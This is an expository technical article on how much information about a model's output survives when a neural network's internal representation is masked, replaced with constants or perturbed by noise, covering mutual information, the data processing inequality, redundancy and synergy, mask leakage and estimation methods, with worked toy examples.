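# How much information about an output survives when a neural network's representation is masked or slightly perturbed

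## What does it mean for a representation to hold information about an output?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, and produces a new list, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. We call the input X and the representation at some middle layer Z. Z is a vector of activations, with perhaps three numbers in a toy example and several thousand in a large language model. The later layers compute the output from Z.

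Researchers often alter Z by setting parts of it to zero, replacing the usual values with a constant, or adding a little noise. They then observe what the network does or test what another program can still recover from the altered vector. Some want to learn what a part of the network does, while others want to train more robust networks or hide information from an attacker. All of them need to know how much information about the output remains, but "output" is ambiguous here.

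### Three things that "output" can mean

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's representations. It uses separate symbols for three quantities: the true label that the data attach to an input (Y), the model's own prediction (Ŷ), and some further property that a researcher looks for in the representation (called C here, for concept). In Belinkov's example, a model judges the sentiment of a text while researchers search its layers for parts of speech, which nobody asked the model to report. A concept need not be grammatical or have a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. The concepts that matter most for safety are tied to behaviour, such as "this request is harmful".

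Suppose a bank's chat assistant must either answer or refuse each request. The bank's reviewers want it to refuse harmful requests and also harmless ones unrelated to banking. Y is the reviewers' verdict, Ŷ is what the assistant does, and C is whether the request is harmful. If training goes badly and the assistant refuses everything, Ŷ never varies, so the representation holds no information about it. The representation may still hold information about whether a request is harmful (C) and whether the reviewers would allow it (Y).

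The three targets behave differently even in an intact network. If the later layers involve no randomness, Z completely determines Ŷ, because the network computes Ŷ only from Z. Z may not determine Y, either because the input itself leaves the label uncertain (two reviewers can disagree about the same message) or because an earlier layer discarded the detail that decided it. A concept can be fully present in Z and have no effect on Ŷ.

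Altering Z results in two predictions, the one the network made from the original vector and the one it makes from the altered vector. The information that the altered vector retains about the model's output normally means information about the original prediction.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

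H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. If half of all requests deserve a refusal, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If nine in ten deserve one, H(Y) falls to about 0.47 bits, since guessing "refuse" is usually right. If all of them do, it is zero.

The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

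I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Suppose again that half of the requests deserve a refusal, and that the first coordinate of Z is positive for all of those and negative for all other requests. Z then determines Y, so H(Y|Z) = 0 and I(Z;Y) = 1 bit. If instead the sign predicts Y correctly for 90 percent of the requests in each group, and the rest of Z adds no information about Y, then H(Y|Z) is about 0.47 bits and I(Z;Y) is about 0.53 bits. So 90 percent accuracy corresponds to only a little over half of the information, and 50 percent accuracy corresponds to none. If the sign is always wrong, the mutual information is 1 bit again, because reversing every prediction makes it correct. Mutual information measures statistical dependence rather than correctness, and it is zero exactly when Z and Y are independent.

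The same formula works for any of the three targets. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use it to estimate how strongly a representation encodes "a concept, label, or downstream behaviour".

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, stress that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation. Doubling every coordinate, rotating the vector or scrambling it by a reversible rule leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged, even though individual neurons may then respond to quite different things. For this reason, they treat a whole layer as a single variable rather than analyzing each neuron separately. They also note the drawback that mutual information does not reflect how complicated a deterministic rule is. A yes-or-no output that can be read from the sign of one coordinate and one that depends on a thousand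 coordinates in a complicated way can both count as one bit.

### Why later layers cannot add information

Let Z′ be anything that a network, or a researcher, computes from Z. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Z;Y) ≥ I(Z′;Y).

Z′ is computed from Z alone, so it can't hold more information about Y than Z does. Yao Xie writes in lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University that "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." For example, two requests with the same Z get the same Z′, so if Z doesn't determine whether the right reply is a refusal, Z′ doesn't either. Adding random numbers doesn't change this, as long as they are unrelated to Y.

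The proof is short. The chain rule for information splits what Z and Z′ jointly reveal about Y in two ways:

I(Z;Y) + I(Z′;Y|Z) = I(Z′;Y) + I(Z;Y|Z′).

The term I(Z′;Y|Z) is the information about Y that Z′ adds when Z is already known, which is zero because Z′ is computed from Z alone. The term I(Z;Y|Z′) is the information that Z adds when only Z′ is known, and it cannot be negative. So I(Z;Y) is at least as large as I(Z′;Y), and the two are equal only when Z adds no information about Y beyond what Z′ holds. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies this argument to successive deterministic layers, using a conditional form of mutual information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write out the full chain for the label, in which the input holds at least as much information about Y as the first layer, the first layer at least as much as the second, and so on to the prediction.

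The word "alone" matters because most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each position in the text. Barez and colleagues describe how each layer adds its results to these vectors, while components called attention heads move information between positions. The vector at a single position can therefore gain information about the target from one layer to the next. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds for all the positions taken together, or for any other set of numbers through which all information must pass to reach later layers.

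The inequality means that processing can't add information, but deep networks are still useful because they can put information into a format that is easier to use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls the theorem very unintuitive from a practical point of view and gives the language model BERT as an example. BERT's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the sentence they came from, but they are far more useful to other models. Researchers call the information that a specified class of readers can extract "usable information". Unlike mutual information, it can grow from one layer to the next.

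### Masking, constant replacement and small perturbation

Suppose that for one particular input the representation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and that across inputs each coordinate typically varies by about 1.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the second coordinate | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 0, 0.5) |
| Masking the direction (1, 1, 0) | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (1.5, −1.5, 0.5) |
| Replacing the second coordinate with its average, here 0.3 | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 0.3, 0.5) |
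| Small perturbation by random noise | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (2.02, −1.01, 0.53) |

Masking makes chosen parts of the representation independent of the input, usually by setting them to zero for every input. The value has to be constant because a coordinate that is zero for one input and 1.4 for another is still informative. The masked part doesn't have to be a coordinate. In the second row of the table, it is the vector's component along a diagonal direction, and this component is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the component leaves no coordinate at zero, but the first two coordinates now sum to zero for every input.

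Constant replacement is masking in which the fixed value can be chosen freely. The average activation is a common choice because the network may seldom produce zero at that place. Barez and colleagues also list random noise with the layer's usual statistics as a replacement. This noise isn't constant, but it still counts as masking because it is independent of the input.

A small perturbation changes the vector by an amount that is small compared with its normal variation, and it usually changes every coordinate slightly. The perturbation can be random noise, as in the table, which differs from one run to the next. It can also be a fixed function of the representation. For example, multiplying (2, −1, 0.5) by 1.01 always gives (2.02, −1.01, 0.505). An adversary can also choose the perturbation by searching for the tiny change that affects the output most. Steering, which adds one fixed vector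 to the activations for every input, counts as a small perturbation only when that vector is short, and researchers often use a long one.

The information that an altered vector Z̃ retains about Y is I(Z̃;Y). By the data processing inequality, this cannot exceed I(Z;Y) if the alteration depends only on Z, with or without independent noise. The inequality does not apply when an adversary uses the correct label to choose the perturbation, because Z̃ then depends on Y directly and not only through Z. In that case, Z̃ could even hold more information about Y than Z did.

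### Absent, unreadable and unused information

A representation holds no information about a target when the mutual information between them is zero. The representation then has the same distribution whatever the target's value, so no method can predict the target better with the representation than without it. Partial loss of information is more common. One method's failure to predict the target doesn't show that the information is completely absent, because another method might succeed.

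A representation can also hold information that some readers can extract and others can't. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the right reply is a refusal exactly when the signs match. The two signs determine whether the reply should be a refusal, so the vector holds the full bit. A linear reader, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, gets at least one of the four combinations wrong whatever weights it uses, but a reader that multiplies the two coordinates gets all four right. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the more extreme example of an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to apply it.

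Finally, a representation can hold information that is easy to read but that the model doesn't use. In its last step, a language model scores each word it could produce by multiplying the representation by that word's row of weights, coordinate by coordinate, and summing. The choice between two words therefore depends only on where the representation lies along the difference between their rows. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this to explain how a probe and the model's own readout can disagree. The probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while the readout's direction is fixed by the two rows. If the representation separates the cases along some other direction, the probe can find information that doesn't show up in the model's choice between the words.

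Suppose the output matrix has the row (1, 0, 0) for "refuse" and (0, 1, 0) for "answer". The vector (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) then gives "refuse" a score of 2.0 and "answer" a score of −1.0, a margin of 3.0. Suppose also that the sign of the third coordinate shows whether the request is harmful. Changing that coordinate from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves the margin at 3.0. A probe would detect harmfulness perfectly, even though harmfulness would have no influence on what the model does.

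*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model causally uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the probing procedure. Researchers train the probe after the network and on a different task, so nothing connects the probe's success to the network's original task. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in Z and see whether the output changes, as in ablation. A claim that information is unused must also specify what the information doesn't affect. Baker and colleagues observe that an internal state can affect another part of the system, such as a memory, without visibly affecting behaviour.

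The network's later layers also use the information in the vector, but their weights are fixed, so they cannot adapt to an altered vector as a newly trained probe can. In the toy model, adding 5 to the second coordinate for every input changes the vector to (2.0, 4.0, 0.5). The margin shifts from 3.0 in favour of "refuse" to 2.0 in favour of "answer", but no information is lost, because subtracting 5 restores the original vector. Setting the third coordinate to zero for every input instead leaves the model's replies unchanged, but it removes all the information about harmfulness if the other two coordinates hold none.

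## How much information survives masking, and how much survives a small perturbation?

Masking or slightly perturbing a representation can remove all of the information about a target or none of it. The result depends mostly on whether the representation stores the target in one coordinate or several, and on how far apart the vectors for different target values are. In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how much information survives.

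### Replacing all or part of a representation with a constant

Suppose a researcher replaces every input's representation with the same vector c. Seeing c reveals nothing about which input came in, so H(Y|c) = H(Y) and

I(c;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|c) = 0.

The retained information is zero bits whether c is all zeros, the average activation or an arbitrary list of numbers, although the later layers may respond very differently to each.

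Masking usually covers only a part of the representation. Call the two parts Z_kept and Z_masked. The altered vector consists of Z_kept and some constants, and the constants add nothing, so the retained information is I(Z_kept;Y). The chain rule then gives the loss:

I(Z;Y) − I(Z_kept;Y) = I(Z_masked;Y|Z_kept).

The right-hand side is the information about Y that the masked part adds when the rest is already known. This can differ from I(Z_masked;Y), the information in the masked part alone, and one can be 0 bits when the other is 1 bit.

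Let Y be a fair bit that is 1 for requests that deserve a refusal and 0 for the others. If the representation is (Y, Y), masking one half loses no information about Y, because the other half still determines it.

Now let A be another fair bit, independent of Y, and let the representation be (A, A xor Y), where the xor ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The second half equals A when Y is 0 and the opposite of A when Y is 1. Either way it is 1 half of the time, so it too is independent of Y. But together the two halves determine Y, because Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Masking either half therefore removes the whole bit of information about Y, even though neither half alone contains any of it.

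*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) uses these two cases to define redundancy (both parts provide the same information) and synergy (only the combination provides it). Williams and Beer add unique information, which one part provides and the other doesn't, and show that a single representation can contain all three. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that an assistant answers, refuses or asks a question, each a third of the time. The first coordinate is 1 only when it refuses, and the second is 1 only when it asks. Under their definition, the total of 1.58 bits consists of 0.58 redundant bits, a third of a bit unique to each coordinate and a third of a bit of synergy.

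| Representation | First part alone | Second part alone | Both parts | Lost by masking the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Y, Y) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (A, A xor Y) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Three replies, two indicators | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bits |

In these terms, masking a part removes its unique information and the synergy but leaves the redundancy. Researchers have since proposed competing definitions of redundancy that divide the bits differently. The loss from masking is the same under every definition, because the unique and synergistic bits always add up to the conditional mutual information I(Z_masked;Y|Z_kept).

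The examples also show that the losses from masking parts one at a time need not sum to the loss from masking them all together. For (Y, Y), the two separate losses sum to 0 bits, although masking both halves removes 1 bit. For (A, A xor Y), they sum to 2 bits, although the representation holds only 1 bit about Y.

Trained networks seem to have a good deal of redundancy. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, many randomly chosen subsets of a layer's neurons performed about as well as the whole layer on a variety of new tasks. In an adversarially trained version of the network, a random tenth of the neurons was more than 90 percent similar to the full layer on a standard similarity measure. The effect varied with the task and with how the network was trained, so there is no fixed fraction of neurons that researchers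 can mask without losing information.

Language models provide some evidence for synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded the activity of attention heads over a range of prompts, computed the synergy and redundancy of every pair, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating the synergistic heads does disproportionate damage on complex tasks. We would expect this from the formula for the loss, but the match is loose because the ranking reduces each head's output to its length and tracks how activity carries over from token to token, not information about a label.

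### Routes around a mask

In the formula I(Z_kept;Y), Z is everything the later layers receive. Researchers often apply the mask to a narrower representation, and information about the target can then reach the later layers through paths the mask doesn't cover.

One route is the skip connection. A transformer or a ResNet adds each layer's result to a running vector instead of replacing the vector, so a layer turns H into H + f(H). Zeroing the layer's contribution f(H) leaves H. But H + f(H) is itself computed from H, so the data processing inequality gives

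I(H;Y) ≥ I(H + f(H);Y).

Counting all token positions together, then, masking the entire contribution of a deterministic layer never reduces the information at that point. If the network's output changes anyway, the reason is that the later layers' fixed weights expected the information in another format. (The argument does not extend to masking one attention head while its neighbours stay active, because the remaining sum may hide something that the full sum showed.)

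Information from a masked component can also survive if another component has already passed it on. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small transformers that sort lists of numbers. In one test, the second attention layer received only the output of the block before it, instead of the whole running vector. Sorting accuracy did not change in 12 of 13 trained models and fell by 0.05 percent in the other. That block had already received the first attention layer's output, and its own output contained the information the second attention layer needed.

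Information can also survive in the vectors at other token positions. In most language models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position. The requests "How do I get rid of a stain" and "How do I get rid of a witness" therefore have identical vectors before the last word, so masking the last position in a layer removes everything that distinguishes them in that layer. If a question mark follows the last word, the question mark's vector may also carry the distinction, and masking only the word's position may then remove none of this information.

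*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position with probability one, so in principle that vector identifies the whole prompt. The proof requires smooth activation functions, random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. The result fails if two words are deliberately given the same embedding, and it can fail if the activations are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts pairwise in several models (about 5 billion pairs) and found no two with the same vector.

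A researcher could therefore mask every position except the last and, in exact arithmetic, lose no information about the prompt or about any target that depends on it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a one-to-one map guarantees a single correct answer, but computing that answer is still difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues built a recovery algorithm that needs the vectors at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

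### Perturbations that are a fixed function of the representation

Consider a perturbation that contains no randomness. It turns z into

φ(z) = z + r(z),

where r is a fixed function. Such a perturbation keeps all of the information if r changes slowly enough from one vector to another. The relevant measure is the Lipschitz constant of r, the smallest number L such that

‖r(a) − r(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all vectors a and b.

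Suppose that L is below 1, and take two different vectors a and b. The distance between their perturbed versions is at least the original distance minus whatever the perturbation can take away:

‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≥ ‖a − b‖ − ‖r(a) − r(b)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖a − b‖ > 0.

Two different vectors therefore never map to the same point, so φ is one-to-one and has an inverse on the vectors it produces. Since φ(Z) is computed from Z, the data processing inequality gives I(φ(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y). Z can also be computed back from φ(Z), so the reverse inequality holds too, and I(φ(Z);Y) = I(Z;Y).

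This is the core of a theorem in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026). The paper states it for the information that activations hold about a user's prompt, but the proof works for any target. The theorem requires the perturbation to be deterministic and φ to be one-to-one, and L < 1 is enough to make φ one-to-one. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues used the same condition in *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) to build image networks that can run backwards, and they note that it isn't necessary. For example, the perturbation r(z) = −3z has L = 3 but turns z into −2z, which is easy to undo.

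The guarantee no longer holds at L = 1. Noorbakhsh and colleagues give the counterexample r(z) = −z, which gives zero when added to any vector z, so no information survives. They also point out that a linear perturbation can cancel only some directions of the vector.

The condition depends on how steeply r varies, not on its size. Adding 100 to every coordinate is a large change, but it has L = 0 and loses no information. A small change can lose information. Suppose a function moves every coordinate toward zero by 0.05, stopping at zero, so that 3.00 becomes 2.95 and anything between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes 0. If the network stores a bit as +0.05 or −0.05 in one coordinate, both values become 0 and the bit is lost. Rounding to the nearest tenth can also merge nearby values.

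Noorbakhsh and colleagues write that the adapters and bounded perturbations proposed as privacy defences satisfy L < 1 in practice. This claim needs checking for each defence, because a bound on the size of the perturbation does not guarantee L < 1, and small initial weights can grow during training. In their experiments, a newly trained attacker still recovered more than 85 percent of tokens through such adapters, which is at least consistent with the claim.

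When the condition holds, a reader who knows r can undo the perturbation step by step. Behrmann and colleagues start from the perturbed vector y and repeat

x_next = y − r(x).

Suppose r(z) = −0.5z, so the perturbed value z + r(z) is half the original, and the original value is 2. The reader sees 1, takes it as a first estimate, and repeatedly replaces the estimate z with 1 − r(z). This gives 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, halving the error each time. In general, each step multiplies the error by at most L, the Lipschitz constant of r, which is below 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) adds that applying several such maps in a row is still invertible.

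Exact arithmetic matters here as well. With L = 0.99, the perturbation may shrink the distance between two vectors to a hundredth of its original value. The map is still one-to-one, but a little rounding or noise afterwards can make the two vectors indistinguishable. Behrmann and colleagues give the corresponding bound for the inverse, which can magnify errors by a factor of at most 1/(1 − L).

### Random noise

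The theorem does not cover random noise, because nobody can subtract a random number without knowing it. The amount of information the noise removes depends on its size relative to the signal.

Let a coordinate carry a graded quantity S, such as how harmful a request is, and suppose that S follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Add independent Gaussian noise N. The information that the noisy value retains about S is

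I(S+N;S) = h(S+N) − h(N),

where h is the version of entropy for continuous quantities. A Gaussian with variance v has h = ½ log₂(2πe·v), and S + N is a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Subtracting gives

I(S+N;S) = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

With signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the noise is typically a tenth the size of the signal, and the coordinate retains 3.33 bits, enough to sort requests into about ten levels of harmfulness. It retains 0.5 bits with noise variance 1 and about 0.007 bits with noise variance 100. The information decreases gradually as the noise grows, and no finite amount of Gaussian noise removes all of it.

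For a yes-or-no target, suppose instead that the coordinate is +1 for requests that deserve a refusal and −1 for the others, equally often, and that the noise has standard deviation 1. Guessing from the sign alone is wrong when the noise pushes the value across zero, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. The guesses therefore carry 1 − H(0.159) ≈ 0.37 bits about the target, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p.

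The noisy value holds more information, about 0.49 bits. A reading of 3 makes +1 about 400 times as likely as −1, while a reading of 0.1 makes it only 1.2 times as likely. The threshold reader treats both readings alike, so it loses the information in that difference.

If the noise has standard deviation 0.25 instead, the sign is wrong about 3 times in 100,000, and the coordinate loses less than a thousandth of a bit. The same noise would limit the graded quantity to about 2 bits. Noise that erases fine gradations can therefore leave a two-valued target nearly intact, provided the network keeps the two values well apart.

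Redundancy also helps against noise. If n coordinates carry the same signal and each receives independent noise, averaging them divides the noise variance by n. The formula becomes ½ log₂(1 + n × signal variance / noise variance). With a signal variance of 1, a hundred copies under noise of variance 1 retain 3.33 bits, the same as one copy under noise of variance 0.01.

### Perturbations shorter than half the gap

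Gaussian noise always destroys some information about the output because it occasionally takes very large values. A perturbation with a strict limit on its length may destroy none, whether it is random or chosen by an adversary.

Suppose the representation is z₀ for one answer and z₁ for the other, a distance Δ apart, and the perturbation e is shorter than Δ/2. The perturbed vector is then less than Δ/2 from its original position. By the triangle inequality, it is at least Δ − ‖e‖ from the other vector, which is more than Δ/2. The nearer of z₀ and z₁ therefore always gives the right answer, and the full bit survives. For example, if the two values are +1 and −1, a change smaller than 1 can't change the sign, but a change of exactly 1 can move either value to 0, making the two answers indistinguishable.

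Many different vectors usually share one answer, and Δ is then the smallest distance between a vector for one answer and a vector for the other. A perturbation can make vectors with the same answer indistinguishable without losing any information about Y.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove a version of this for whole prompts. Their algorithm still recovers the exact text if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidate tokens. They also measured distances between the last-position vectors of their 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. All of those prompts would therefore remain distinguishable with an error smaller than 0.0005 after the first layer, or 0.31 after the last. Prompts outside the sample may be closer together.

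The bound describes the worst case, in which an adversary aims the whole perturbation from one vector toward another. Random noise is usually far from this case. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each has a length of about 0.64, twice the limit of 0.31. But only the part of the noise that points from one vector toward the other can cause confusion, and that part still has a standard deviation of 0.01. It would have to reach 31 standard deviations to confuse the closest pair.

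### Does masking always remove more?

Masking part of a representation presumably removes more information than slightly perturbing it. For images, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) contrasts noise and blurring, which preserve much of the information in the affected region, with a full mask, which removes the region completely.

As a general rule, the assumption is false. Let two coordinates each store the same fair bit as +0.05 or −0.05, and let the other coordinates vary by hundreds without having anything to do with the target. Masking one of the two copies leaves the other, so the full bit survives. Now add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to every coordinate instead. Each copy has signal variance 0.0025, and the two copies together give a ratio of signal to noise of 0.005. The Gaussian formula is an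 upper limit for any signal of a given variance, so the retained information is at most

½ log₂(1.005) ≈ 0.0036 bits.

The best possible reader would now guess correctly about 53 percent of the time.

This noise is small by the usual standard because it changes the vector as a whole by less than 1 percent, but it is 20 times as large as the signal that matters. Whether noise of standard deviation 1 is small in a real model depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that activations reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These maxima come from a few outlying coordinates, and a coordinate that is large but nearly constant contributes little variation. Still, the maxima suggest that the size of the noise relative to the whole vector is a poor guide to how much information the noise removes.

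The counterexample works only if the bit is stored in just a few coordinates. If the network spread it over 4,000 coordinates at the same amplitude of 0.05, averaging them would raise the signal-to-noise ratio to 10. A reader would then get the bit wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time, and more than 0.99 bits would survive.

The claim holds if the perturbation affects only the part that the mask would have erased. The altered vector then still contains Z_kept, so it retains at least I(Z_kept;Y) however strong the noise is. Balasubramanian and Feizi's contrast is correct in this form because it concerns a single region of an image. The claim also holds for any mask if the perturbation is one-to-one or shorter than half the gap, because such a perturbation removes no information. It holds trivially if the mask covers the whole representation.

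When noise affects every coordinate and a mask covers only some, either can remove more information about the output Y. Masking removes more exactly when I(Z_masked;Y|Z_kept), the information that only the masked part can supply, exceeds the loss from noise. If Y takes finitely many values, the loss from Gaussian noise shrinks to zero along with the variance, so sufficiently weak noise always removes less than a mask that removes any information. How weak the noise must be depends on the spacing of the representation vectors. A mask that covers only redundant copies removes no information, so any noise that removes some does more damage.

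### When the mask itself carries information

These results all assume that the mask covers the same coordinates for every input. Many methods instead choose what to hide separately for each input, for example by erasing the pixels that mattered most to a classifier. The position of the mask can then reveal the information it was meant to hide.

Masking a representation can increase the information it holds about the output. Suppose the representation is (1, 1) for every input, so it holds no information, and the mask zeroes the first coordinate when a request is harmful and the second when it is harmless. The result is (0, 1) or (1, 0), which determines the answer, so the information rises from 0 bits to 1 if both kinds of request are equally common. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the choice of mask used information from outside the representation. If the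 choice depends only on the representation Z, the masked version can't hold more information about the output Y than I(Z;Y), but the positions of the zeros can still preserve information that the erased values held.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyze this problem for methods that score the importance of each pixel in an image. A common way to test such a method is to erase the pixels it ranks highest, train a new classifier on the altered images, and see how far the accuracy falls. If M is the mask and X′ the altered image, the chain rule splits the retained information into three terms:

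I(X′;Y) = I(X′;Y|M) + I(M;Y) − I(M;Y|X′).

The first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape and position. The third is the part of the mask's information that the altered image does not reveal, and subtracting it corrects for the mask. Filling the erased pixels with one recognizable colour reveals where the mask was, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information is counted.

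In Rong and colleagues' example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good method marks the object, and the mask erases it. The new classifier can still get the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the good method a bad score.

The effect is large on real images. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With one scoring method, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a classifier that saw the full images. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy, implies that these masks held at least about 1.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the category.

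ROAD (Remove and Debias) makes erased pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Eight scoring methods were ranked twice, once by erasing the most important pixels first and once by erasing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 when the erased pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this filling relies on properties of images, which limits ROAD to vision. It uses the resemblance between neighbouring pixels, which neighbouring coordinates in a language model's activations generally lack.

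Balasubramanian and Feizi studied the same leak in a network they did not retrain. They erased the main object from ImageNet photographs, once with a mask in the shape of the object and once with that mask cut into quarters and rearranged. The network may be able to recognise sunglasses from the shape of the hole they leave. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks reduced accuracy much less than a method they designed to keep the outline from affecting the network. Colour probably explains some of this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. Training the network on images with grey patches made it more robust on average, but it still seemed to rely on the outline for sunglasses.

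The classifier that Rong and colleagues trained on masks shows that the information is available. Testing a network without retraining it shows only whether that network uses the information. Even if a masking method stops the network from responding to the mask's outline, another classifier may still be able to detect it.

A mixture-of-experts language model produces an input-dependent mask in normal operation, because each layer contains many small subnetworks ("experts") and activates only a few of them for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded only which experts the model gpt-oss-20b selected, not any activation values. A decoder trained on these selections recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages. A simpler decoder given the selections for one token at a time recovered 63.1 percent, so the selections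 for other tokens carry part of the information.

This is less surprising given how many selections are possible. Each layer picks 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or at most 15.1 bits. Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. One layer's selection therefore can't distinguish every token, but the model has 24 layers, so the upper limit is 363 bits per token. Because the selections are far from uniform and overlap between layers, Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the real total is no more than 206 bits. Replacing some of the recorded selections with random experts lowered the decoder's accuracy but did not eliminate the leak.

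## How can the remaining information be measured?

We could calculate exact bit counts for the toy representations because we knew how often each vector occurs with each value of the target. With a real network, researchers have only a finite sample of inputs, and each vector may have thousands of coordinates, so they estimate the mutual information or, more often, put a lower bound on it.

### Why mutual information is hard to measure in a real network

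Much of the early work measured I(X;Z), the information a representation Z holds about the network's input X. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked it during training and observed a long phase in which it seemed to fall. They called this compression and linked it to the network's success on new inputs.

In most networks with no internal randomness, the true value of I(X;Z) can't fall during training. If the input varies continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite for many common activation functions (Geiger, 2020, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*). A number with unlimited precision can hold unlimited detail about the input. If the only possible inputs are the examples in a dataset, almost any choice of weights gives each example its own vector, so I(X;Z) is the logarithm of the number of examples. For the 4,096 inputs that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, this is 12 bits before, during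 and after training.

The information in a representation about a label, I(Z;Y), is finite when there are finitely many labels. But if every example in the dataset has its own vector and one label, the vector determines the label, so I(Z;Y) equals its maximum, H(Y), even in an untrained network.

The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed came from their estimation method, which divided each neuron's range into bins and treated all activations in a bin as equal. Geiger illustrates the effect with 512 examples that form four clusters, one for each of four equally common classes. If the bins are wider than the gaps within clusters but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimate of I(Z;Y) is about 2 bits, which is correct. Much wider bins put most examples together, and the estimate drops to nearly zero. Very narrow bins separate almost all the examples, and the estimate of I(X;Z)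 rises to about 9 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 512. The estimate of I(Z;Y) is still 2 bits, but it would be even if the labels were random, because a bin with one example contains only one label.

Binning is a poor way to compare altered representations. Halving every activation loses no information, because it can be reversed, but it changes the estimate exactly as doubling the bin width would. Geiger adds that estimates can violate the data processing inequality, so a later layer can appear to hold more information about the label than an earlier one.

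The problem is smaller in networks whose activations can take only a few values, because different inputs often produce the same vector. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the exact mutual information in such low-precision networks.

### Building noise into the network

A second solution is to make the network itself random. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both during training and afterwards. If two inputs produce vectors that are much closer together than the noise is wide, the later layers can hardly distinguish them. I(X;Z) is then finite, and it depends on where the network places its vectors. (Some attribution methods instead add noise to a finished model, to count the bits that each part of an input supplies.)

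A little noise did not hurt performance. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors in 10,000 images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

The simplest network that Goldfeld and colleagues studied has one neuron and four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The neuron's weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and I(X;Z) is 0 bits. Training first moves the four outputs apart, and I(X;Z) rises toward 2 bits if the inputs are equally common. The three outputs of the first class then converge at the flat end of the activation function until the noise hides the differences between them. I(X;Z) falls to 0.81 bits because only the class can still be recovered from the output, but no information about the label is lost.

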